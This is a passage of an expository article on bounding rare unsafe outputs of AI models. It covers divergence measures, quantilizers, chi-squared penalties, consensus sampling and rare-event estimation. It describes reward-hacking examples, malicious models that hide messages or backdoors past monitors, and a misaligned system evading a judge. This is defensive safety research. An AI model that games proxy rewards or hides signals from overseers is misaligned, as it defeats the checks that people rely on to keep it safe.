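| Chi-squared | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0004 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.002 |
| Max divergence | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 |

The same numerical limit is therefore stricter under some measures than under others. The model that says "yes" slightly too often easily meets a limit of 0.01 on reverse KL but fails the same limit on max divergence. In the disk example, the model that compresses the logs too often has a max divergence of 0.29, and the model that wipes the disk has an infinite max divergence.

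Cryptographers had a similar problem with signature schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Security proofs for some of these schemes assume that a program draws random numbers from an exact bell-curve distribution, but a real computer only approximates it. Suppose an attacker could forge a signature with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸ if the distribution were exact. A bound based on total variation distance (which cryptographers call statistical distance) adds the distance to that probability, so the approximation error would have to be about as small as 2⁻¹²⁸, which takes slow, very precise arithmetic. A bound based on a Rényi divergence of high order roughly multiplies the probability by a factor instead, so a much coarser approximation is enough. This works because forgery is rare, and it helps less when the attacker only has to guess which of two messages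 someone encrypted, since a random guess is right half the time.

### Quantilizers

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system whose design limits the ratio. It ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by how useful they seem and picks at random from the best fraction q. Outputs in that fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. The max divergence is therefore ln(1/q), and for any cost that is never negative:

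expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

If the trusted distribution is P_H and q is 0.01, the probability that the quantilizer produces an unsafe output is at most one in ten million. It reaches this bound if the ranking wrongly places every unsafe output in the top 1%.

Drawing 100 answers from the trusted source and keeping the best one gives the same limit. The best answer can be unsafe only if at least one of the 100 is, which has probability at most 100 × P_H(U).

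A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a reverse KL of 4.6 nats from its trusted distribution. This number alone is consistent with an unsafe rate as high as about 25%. Knowing how the system selects its outputs lowers the upper bound to 10⁻⁷.

The guarantee gets weaker as the task gets harder. If only one human answer in a million solves a problem, q has to be about one in a million to find such an answer reliably, and the ceiling rises to 0.001. The developer also needs a trusted distribution to sample from. If an imitator with an unsafe rate of 10⁻⁴ replaces the humans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may be unsafe 1% of the time.

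### Chi-squared penalties in reinforcement learning

A developer can also use chi-squared divergence as a penalty during training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study systems that learn from a proxy reward, which stands in for a true reward that nobody can measure directly. They assume that the two rewards have a correlation of r in the situations that arise under a trusted base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If one measures both gains over the base policy in standard deviations, then:

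true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy's χ² from the base policy is 1. The term after the minus sign is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement when the proxy gain is below 0.6. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for any proxy gain.

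The theorem uses the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only the actions chosen in each situation, and small changes in those choices can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the distribution of actions but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, the two penalties are the same.

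Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments:

- In traffic control, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is a short total commute. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely.
- In pandemic mitigation, the system sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
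- In glucose monitoring, the system gives insulin, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In language-model training, a small reward model provides the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In a simple grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for the best version and strength of each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

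| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best KL | Best chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Chi-squared did better in four environments and KL in one. The differences in the pandemic and language-model tests were smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs. For glucose monitoring, whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy mattered far more than the choice of divergence. With penalties on actions alone, the KL and chi-squared policies both scored slightly below the base policy.

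These results measure average reward, so they don't show how often the policies did something catastrophic. Laidlaw and colleagues also estimated the occupancy penalty, by training a detector to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Like any learned detector, it can miss behaviour that is absent from its training data.

### Why these guarantees come from the design

A finite sample of outputs can't establish that the max divergence or chi-squared divergence is small, because the model might occasionally do something that no human ever does, which would make the divergence infinite. The same is true of reverse KL.

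A developer can still guarantee a bound on the ratio through the system's design. The quantilizer's limit of 1/q follows from its selection rule, so proving it doesn't require observing an unsafe output. However, the program must be able to sample from the reference distribution or calculate its probabilities. For text, the reference is therefore usually another model, and the guarantee holds relative to humans only if that model is as safe as they are. The alternative is to have a human available to act when the system is unsure.

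### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues take this second approach in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the human demonstrator and gives each a weight. As it watches the demonstrator act, it raises the weights of the models that predicted the actions well. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
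2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose an imitator is learning to administer the server with the full disk and has kept two models of the human administrators. One is accurate, and the other is Model 1's distribution, which wipes the disk 10% of the time. The lowest probabilities that either model gives each action are 0.4 for deleting temporary files, 0.3 for compressing logs, 0.2 for asking the owner and 0 for wiping the disk. These add up to 0.9, so the imitator asks an administrator 10% of the time and never wipes the disk.

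As long as an accurate model is among those it keeps, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the human would. Asking the human can raise the action's total probability slightly, because the human then chooses as usual and may pick the same action. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the total is at most (1 + θ) times the probability that the human would choose the action. In the example, the total probability of compressing the logs is 33% instead of 30%. The (1 + θ) factors multiply over a long history, so the guarantee depends on how quickly the imitator stops asking.

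Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most:

S = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Here w is the accurate model's initial weight. The requests may never stop, but they become rare. The imitator always keeps the accurate model with probability at least 1 − α/w.

They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it queried the agent an average of 487 times. In 20 runs, no client noticed enough of a difference to leave.

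The main theorem bounds the probability that the imitator always keeps the accurate model and a bad event still occurs within t steps. For an event that humans cause with a very small probability h, the bound is roughly:

t² × S / (ln(1/h))³

The bound approaches zero as h does, unlike the bound from an additive guarantee, but it shrinks extremely slowly. In the favourable case of two possible actions, a single step, w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, S is 120,000. For h = 10⁻⁹, the full formula then gives a bound of about 11, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The human probability would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰² to bring the bound down to 0.01.

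At these settings, the imitator also has up to a 20% chance of dropping the accurate model at some point, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens then. Lowering α to 10⁻¹⁰ reduces this chance to at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ but multiplies S by 10²⁷. The theorem proves that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but its constants are far too large for the running example.

It also requires the list to contain an exactly accurate model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. Developers must choose α well below w without knowing w. The event bound further assumes that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the imitator watch many demonstrations before it acts. This usually raises the accurate model's weight, unless most models on the list predict the same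 behaviour.

### Near access-freeness

Research on copyright has produced bounds with much better constants. A language model should almost never reproduce a protected text, although that text may have been in its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the model with a "safe" model that had no access to the text. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, its max divergence from the safe model for that work is at most k bits. One bit is a factor of two, so for every event E:

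P(E) ≤ 2^k × P_safe(E)

A model that has never seen a particular long poem is extremely unlikely to write it by chance. Even with k = 10, the protected model is at most 1,024 times as likely as that model to write it.

Vyas and colleagues also prove a version for reverse KL. It requires the log ratio between the two models to stay within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ. Then:

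P(E) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) × P_safe(E) + δ

The last term is additive. If δ is 0.01, the bound again allows the event to occur in about 1% of outputs.

To build a model with a small max divergence, they split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For each output they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to one. Before rescaling, they add up to the overlap between the two models, which is 1 − TV. Therefore:

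P(E) ≤ P_safe(E) / (1 − TV)

Suppose the distance between the two models is 0.01 because each reproduces a different protected work 1% of the time. The combined model is within 0.01 of both, but it reproduces either work at most 1.01 times as often as the model that wasn't trained on it. So when two models are 0.01 apart, a program can provide a strong guarantee by using their probabilities to filter out what they disagree on. But a finished system that is 0.01 from humans could still produce unsafe outputs.

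The computer scientist Aloni Cohen proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026) that near access-free models can still allow verbatim copying, a critique that first appeared in 2025. One of his counterexamples uses a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas. When a user enters the description, the model trained on that work outputs the work with certainty, while the other model gives it only a minute probability. The overlap between the two distributions is therefore minute and contains only the protected work, so rescaling raises the work's probability to one. The bound above still holds, but 1 − TV is so close to zero that the bound is meaningless.

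Aloni Cohen's other counterexample works however small k is, because it uses many prompts. Suppose an access-free model answers with a fair coin flip, and the protected model biases the coin towards the side that matches one bit of its training data. With k = 0.01, that side can come up about 50.3% of the time. A user who asks often enough can identify the bit, and then recover the others in the same way. Cohen proves that the number of prompts needed to reconstruct the whole dataset grows only polynomially with the dataset's length and with 1/k.

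He accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings. His alternative definition compares what a user has at the end of a whole interaction to what the same user would have had if the model had never had access to the work. For safety, the counterexample means that U must include harmful results that a user assembles from many harmless-looking answers, and the bound must cover all those answers together.

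*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical system, which keeps a capable model close to a safe one while it writes. The safe model is small and trained only on openly licensed text, and the capable one is larger and may have memorised protected books. For each token, the system mixes the two models' distributions to stay as close as possible to the larger model without exceeding a limit on reverse KL from the small one. It saves any unused part of the limit for later tokens, and starts with a lower limit if the prompt looks like a text that the larger model has memorised.

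On passages from 16 novels, the method removed up to 75% of the measured difference in copying between the larger model and the safe one. It took about 10% more time in one pairing. The main guarantee limits reverse KL, so its upper bound on the probability of a rare event is much higher than the same limit on max divergence would give. He and colleagues prove that the method also works with max divergence.

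### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, adapt the idea of overlap to models that may be malicious. Their algorithm receives k models, of which it assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. It also receives a number of rounds, R. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output y from it.
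2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

It returns the first output it accepts. If it accepts none in R rounds, it abstains.

The acceptance rule makes the algorithm unlikely to accept an output that only one model is likely to produce. If a malicious model gives an output a probability of 0.5 and a safe model gives it 10⁻¹², then with k = 2 and s = 1 the algorithm accepts it about four times in a trillion. If both models give an output the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it.

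The proof that this limits the risk is short. The chance of drawing y in a round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying it by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest. This can't be larger than the average over the s safe models, because no s of the numbers have a smaller sum than the s smallest. Adding up over the outputs in U, the chance of returning an unsafe output in any one round is at most the average unsafe rate of the safe models. Over R rounds:

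P(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average unsafe rate of the safe models)

The algorithm does not have to recognise unsafe outputs. Kalai and colleagues consider this its main advantage, because a model can hide a message in an image or a vulnerability in a program so well that no efficient inspection finds it. They also prove that malicious models can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information through one output (about 4.4 bits for R = 20), though repeated use can reveal more.

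Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Z is the chance of accepting an output in one round, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. With two models and s = 1, Z is their overlap, 1 − TV, so the probability of abstaining is TV^R. The table assumes that one of the two models is unsafe once in a billion outputs and that nothing is known about the other.

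| Rounds (R) | Ceiling on unsafe outputs | Abstains at TV 0.01 | Abstains at TV 0.9 | Abstains at TV 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | almost never | 12% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | almost never | almost never | 14% |

With unlimited rounds, the algorithm never abstains and produces the same distribution as the method of Vyas and colleagues, so Aloni Cohen's first counterexample also applies to it. A fixed number of rounds prevents that failure, because the algorithm nearly always abstains when the overlap is tiny. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule achieves both a lower abstention rate and a lower worst-case risk ratio for the same models.

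With s = 1, a malicious model can force the algorithm to abstain by assigning zero probability to everything the safe model would write. A safe majority prevents this. For example, if two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, whatever the third model does.

In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on three sources built from an open image model. Two produced ordinary images, and the third produced images with a hidden 20-digit card number. Picking a source at random would give a compromised image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned a compromised image on 30 prompts, though with so few prompts its true rate could be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when given one round and on none when given four. This was an easy test, because both ordinary sources were the same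 model and so overlapped completely.

Separate language models overlap far less, especially in long texts. A gap of 0.001 per token can produce a total variation distance of 0.99 over 5,000 tokens. At that distance, the algorithm would abstain 82% of the time with R = 20. Kalai and colleagues note that earlier experiments found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. They expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. For longer texts, they suggest having large models write hints for a small, trusted model that produces the final output.

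The guarantee also depends on the models not sharing faults. To get a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) past the algorithm, an attacker has to plant it in more than k − s of the models. Prompts that defeat safety training often work on many models at once, and then consensus offers little protection. It also offers little protection against any dangerous behaviour that all the models learned from similar data.

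### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it takes the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. For each, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities that the n models give it, and it returns the output with the largest sum. The bound on the risk becomes:

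P(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average unsafe rate of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Here ρ is the probability that this last step returns an unsafe output. The paper treats the new term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows, but it is negligible only if Z isn't tiny. With two models, s = 1 and R = 20, the new term can be as large as 0.12 when the TV is 0.9 and 0.98 when the TV is 0.999. The variant replaces abstention with the kind of additive risk that consensus sampling was meant to avoid.

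In simulations, the original algorithm abstained 76% of the time on average and returned an output from a safe model 13% of the time. The variant returned an output from a safe model 77% of the time. It gave far more usable answers, and a larger share of its answers came from safe models. But about 23% of its runs returned an output from an unsafe model, compared with about 12% for the original. Not every output from an unsafe model is harmful, but for catastrophic events the number of such outputs matters more than their share of the answers.

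When the algorithm abstains, a developer could instead pass the prompt to a trusted human, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator does when its models disagree. This adds at most P_H(U) to the risk. In the running example, with R = 20 and a safe model that is as careful as the humans, the upper bound on the risk would rise only from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. At a TV of 0.999, however, the human would have to answer 98% of the prompts.

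## Distances that weight outputs by the harm they can do

Total variation distance, KL divergence and the ratio bounds do not depend on what an output does. An evaluator who knows which outputs are harmful can instead use a task-weighted distance, which either includes only selected differences between the model and the humans or weights each difference by the harm it can do.

### Multiplying each difference by a cost

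Let c(x) be the cost of output x, which is never negative. The cost-weighted distance is:

Σ c(x) × |P_M(x) − P_H(x)|

The gap in expected cost is the same sum without the absolute-value signs, so it can't be larger:

|E_M[cost] − E_H[cost]| ≤ Σ c(x) × |P_M(x) − P_H(x)|

If every output costs ½, the cost-weighted distance equals TV.

In the disk example, suppose each harmless answer has a weight of 1 and wiping the disk has a weight of 1,000. Model 1's probability of deleting temporary files is 0.1 too low and its probability of wiping the disk is 0.1 too high, so it scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.1. Model 2's probability of deleting temporary files is also 0.1 too low, but its probability of compressing the logs is 0.1 too high, so it scores 0.2. Both models have a TV of 0.1, so multiplying TV by the largest weight gives the same limit on extra harm for each, about 100.

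Setting the cost of harmless outputs to zero removes harmless style from the distance. Take the perfect copy of the trusted humans that adds "Written by an AI" to every output, and let unsafe outputs cost 1 and all others 0. Its TV from the humans is 1, but its cost-weighted distance is only 2 × 10⁻⁹. (The true gap in unsafe outputs is zero. The sum counts them twice, once with the added line and once without.)

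Weighting outputs by harm does not make rare ones easier to find. If a model wipes the disk once in a million requests and each wipe costs $1 million, the expected damage is $1 per request. But a sample of 10,000 requests would have a 99% chance of containing no wipes, in which case the estimated damage would be zero.

### Comparing average scores on a family of tests

Like TV, the cost-weighted sum depends on human probabilities that nobody knows for real text. But an evaluator can give every sampled output a score and compare the two averages. A test, f, is any rule that gives each output a number. For example, a harm checker gives 1 to outputs that it considers unsafe and 0 to the rest. An integral probability metric is the largest difference in average score over a chosen family F of tests:

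d_F = the maximum, over all tests f in F, of |E_M[f] − E_H[f]|

If F contains every test with values from 0 to 1, the metric is TV, and the optimal detector is the test with the largest difference in expected score. If F contains every test whose score for x lies between −c(x) and c(x), the metric is the cost-weighted distance. If F contains only the cost function, the metric is the gap in expected cost.

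Many standard distances, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, restrict the family to smooth tests, which give similar outputs similar scores. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes the maximum mean discrepancy as suitable for smooth variations, but warns that it might miss subtle or localised differences and that no single test is best for every purpose. Rare unsafe outputs are localised differences. "Wipe the disk" and "do not wipe the disk" also have similar wording, so a test that varies slowly with the wording would give them almost the same score.

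A small family has a great advantage over TV, which is that its metric has a measurable upper limit. Suppose an evaluator picks K checkers with scores from 0 to 1 and applies them to n independent outputs from each source. With 95% confidence, every measured gap is within this margin of the true one:

margin = √(ln(40K)/n)

With 1,000 checkers, about 106,000 outputs from each source give a margin of 0.01. With a million checkers, 175,000 are enough, because the required number of outputs grows only with the logarithm of K. With this margin, if the largest measured gap is 0.005, no true gap in the family exceeds 0.015. If one of the checkers recognises U perfectly, then P_M(U) ≤ P_H(U) + 0.015, even if nobody knows which checker it is.

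This fails for the family of all tests, which includes a test that gives 1 to exactly the model outputs in the sample. For long texts that never repeat, that test's measured gap is 1 even if the two sources are identical. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) cites a related theorem by Devroye and Györfi that no empirical probability measure converges in total variation for all distributions. The evaluator therefore has to fix the family before seeing the outputs and choose one small enough for a complete search, which training a neural network does not provide.

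### Differences that change a decision

A distance can also depend on what someone would do about the outputs. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, consider a person who must choose one action before seeing the output. The H-entropy of a distribution is the lowest expected loss that the person can achieve:

H(P) = the minimum, over all actions a, of E_P[loss(x, a)]

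If two distributions call for different actions, a person who faces an equal mixture of them has to compromise. One version of their H-divergence measures the cost of this compromise:

H-divergence = H(½P_M + ½P_H) − ½(H(P_M) + H(P_H))

Suppose the server's owner can pay 20 for a backup before each request. Without a backup, a wiped disk costs 1,000, and the other answers cost nothing. When human administrators answer, the owner does best without a backup and pays nothing. When Model 1 answers, going without a backup costs 100 on average, so the owner buys one for 20. If the owner doesn't know which of the two will answer, buying the backup for 20 is still better. Model 1's divergence is therefore 20 − ½(20 + 0) = 10. Model 2 never wipes the disk, so its divergence is zero.

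Zhao and colleagues prove that the divergence is zero exactly when the two distributions share an optimal action. A zero divergence can therefore hide a serious difference in safety. Suppose Model 3 differs from the humans only in wiping the disk 1% of the time when it should delete temporary files. Going without a backup then has an average loss of 10, which is less than the loss of 20 from making one. Skipping the backup is therefore the best action with both Model 3 and the humans, and the divergence is zero. The table compares the measures, using a loss of 1 for harmless answers in the third and fourth columns.

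| Model | TV | Cost-weighted distance | Gap in expected cost | H-divergence for the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (wipes the disk 10% of the time) | 0.1 | 100.1 | 99.9 | 10 |
| Model 2 (compresses the logs too often) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 (wipes the disk 1% of the time) | 0.01 | 10.01 | 9.99 | 0 |

Choosing a different decision problem fixes this. If the person must predict the harm of the next output and is scored by squared error, the H-entropy is the variance of the harm. The divergence is then a quarter of the squared difference in expected harm, so it is zero only if the expected harms are equal. If the person must instead assign a probability to every output and is scored by log loss, the divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence and is zero only for identical distributions.

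Zhao and colleagues mainly tested the idea by using it to decide whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. They shuffled the samples between the sets many times, recomputed the divergence each time, and reported a difference only if the original divergence was among the largest 5%. On four datasets, they compared their method with six others that had the same false-alarm rate, and they report that theirs detected real differences more often. They also used it to estimate the extra cost of keeping the same energy infrastructure while the climate changes, and to look for the features that best predict income. Race entered the top five features when they gave more weight to errors about high earners, and marital status and relationship entered when they gave more weight to errors about low earners.

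None of these experiments concerned rare harm. The estimates converge if losses are bounded, but the sampling error grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. When the two sources are identical, about 88,000 samples from each are enough to keep the estimate below 1% of the largest loss with 95% confidence. A later paper, *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues, 2025), also builds the quality of downstream decisions into a distance between datasets.

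### Counting unsafe outputs

An evaluator with a checker for U may not need a distance at all. If the model's unsafe rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs contain no unsafe one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the checker finds nothing in n outputs, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that:

P_M(U) ≤ 3/n

For example, if a perfect checker flags none of 106,000 model outputs, P_M(U) is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The family of 1,000 checkers needed that many outputs from each source for a margin of 0.01 because the general formula allows for tests whose scores vary widely. If all 1,000 checkers flag nothing, a limit that holds for all of them at once is about 9 × 10⁻⁵. The human outputs add almost nothing when humans hardly ever do what the checker looks for.

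Comparison is still useful for harms that people also cause. If an assistant gives wrong medical advice in 2% of its answers, an evaluator deciding whether it should replace a doctor needs to know how often doctors give wrong advice. A search through many checkers can also reveal a gap nobody expected.

To confirm a limit of one in a billion, the evaluator needs three billion outputs and a very good checker. If the checker misses half of the unsafe outputs, the number rises to six billion. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, someone has to read about 300,000 false alarms for every three billion outputs. The miss rate measured on the checker's test examples must also hold for the model's unsafe outputs, which may look different.

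### Making rare outputs common

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of outputs needed. The evaluator samples from a proposal, a distribution under which unsafe outputs are common. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each unsafe output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose the proposal makes every unsafe output 100 million times as likely. If 100 of 1,000 samples are unsafe, each counts as 10⁻⁸, and the estimated probability of an unsafe output under the original model is 100 × 10⁻⁸/1,000 = 10⁻⁹.

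Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this and another approach on three small language models. Each method estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top prediction when the input was a random string of tokens, such as English words or pieces of Python code. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each input distribution. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

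Two methods used importance sampling, which requires finding inputs that trigger the token. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before giving an answer. The better extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so 65,536 samples yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but extrapolation can work when nobody can find a trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

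These results make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) looked at the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no trigger and returned zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their own method divides the problem into steps, much as a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine successive one-in-ten chances. Its estimates were closer to the true probabilities on average but were sometimes severely low. Extrapolation scored better when the penalty for underestimates was high, as it would be in a safety test.

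Safety evaluators usually care about whole answers rather than single tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimated how often a model answers each of 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), using another model to judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. They also used importance sampling, and their proposal was the same model with its activations altered to make it less likely to refuse. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

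Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimates. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The lower figure is uncertain because a check with 10,000 samples is too small to confirm a probability of one in a million. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

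Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the proposal. They repeatedly changed a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In one group of events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used for training. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged over such events.

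A low estimate is not an upper bound, because the proposal may miss some of the ways a failure can happen. Suppose an agent can delete a database in two ways, with probabilities of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰, and the proposal makes only the less likely way common. Almost every run of the estimator then returns about 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the true total, and the samples look consistent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed samples cannot prove that the proposal covers unobserved paths. Their method also needs a signal to guide the training, such as the probability of a delete command, so someone has to know roughly how the failure would occur.

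Other methods don't use a modified model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but devote more of the budget to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often twelve models, including two frontier models, consume extreme amounts of computing resources. But researchers have checked estimates at 10⁻⁹ only for small models and events that a simple program can recognise. For harmful answers judged by another model, they have checked estimates only down to about 10⁻⁴.

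### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A model may also fail because a rare prompt arrives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The method has three steps:

1. For each prompt in the small set, estimate the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
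2. Take the ten prompts with the highest p and fit a straight line to the relation between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of the prompt's rarity.
3. Extend the line to prompts too rare to appear in the small set.

On such a line, the exponent of p shrinks by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast for the riskiest in 10,000 is 10^(−4.5), or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and for the riskiest in 100,000 about 4 × 10⁻⁴. A model that looks safe on 1,000 prompts may therefore fail within a few thousand samples on a prompt that a busy service would receive every day.

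In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the maximum over 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the set sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have taken far more computation. Angell and colleagues replaced that proxy with their own estimates and again got accurate forecasts, but their larger set of prompts was only a little more than twice the size of the smaller one.

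The forecast assumes that the small set contains the same kinds of prompts as the large one. If the small set lacks the type of prompt on which a model fails, the ten highest probabilities provide no information about that type. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found this weakness when forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The prompts were toxic ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. The paper proposes training models so that their worst scores become easier to forecast.

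### Harms without a checker

A task-weighted distance only covers harms somebody has thought of. An output that nobody recognised as dangerous has a weight of zero, so it adds nothing to the distance however often the model produces it. The methods for estimating rare outputs have the same gap, because each starts from a definition of the event. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge.

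The event can be defined broadly. Wu and Hilton suggest asking a language model whether a program contains bugs and counting each "yes" as an occurrence, but this covers only the bugs the model can find.

A cautious evaluator could reverse the default and give every output a high weight until someone has confirmed that it is harmless. This is easy in the disk example, which has only four answers. But nearly every long text is new, so nearly all would get the same high weight, and the distance would be close to a multiple of TV. The marked copy of the trusted humans would again seem as dangerous as possible. To avoid that, the evaluator would have to show that whole classes of outputs are equivalent, for example that adding the line never changes the harm.

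TV is still appealing for harms that nobody has listed, because a bound on it covers every event. A detector can also find a difference without anyone specifying what to look for. Suppose an assistant that configures servers starts to leave an obscure port open in 5% of its answers, which human administrators never do, and no harm checker tests for this. A detector trained on human and model answers could learn to recognise the open port, and an engineer who read the flagged answers could see the danger and write a checker for it.

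This works only for differences that are common enough to learn from and visible to the detector. A bound on total variation distance would also cover a very rare or well-hidden flaw, but it would have to come from how the system was built.
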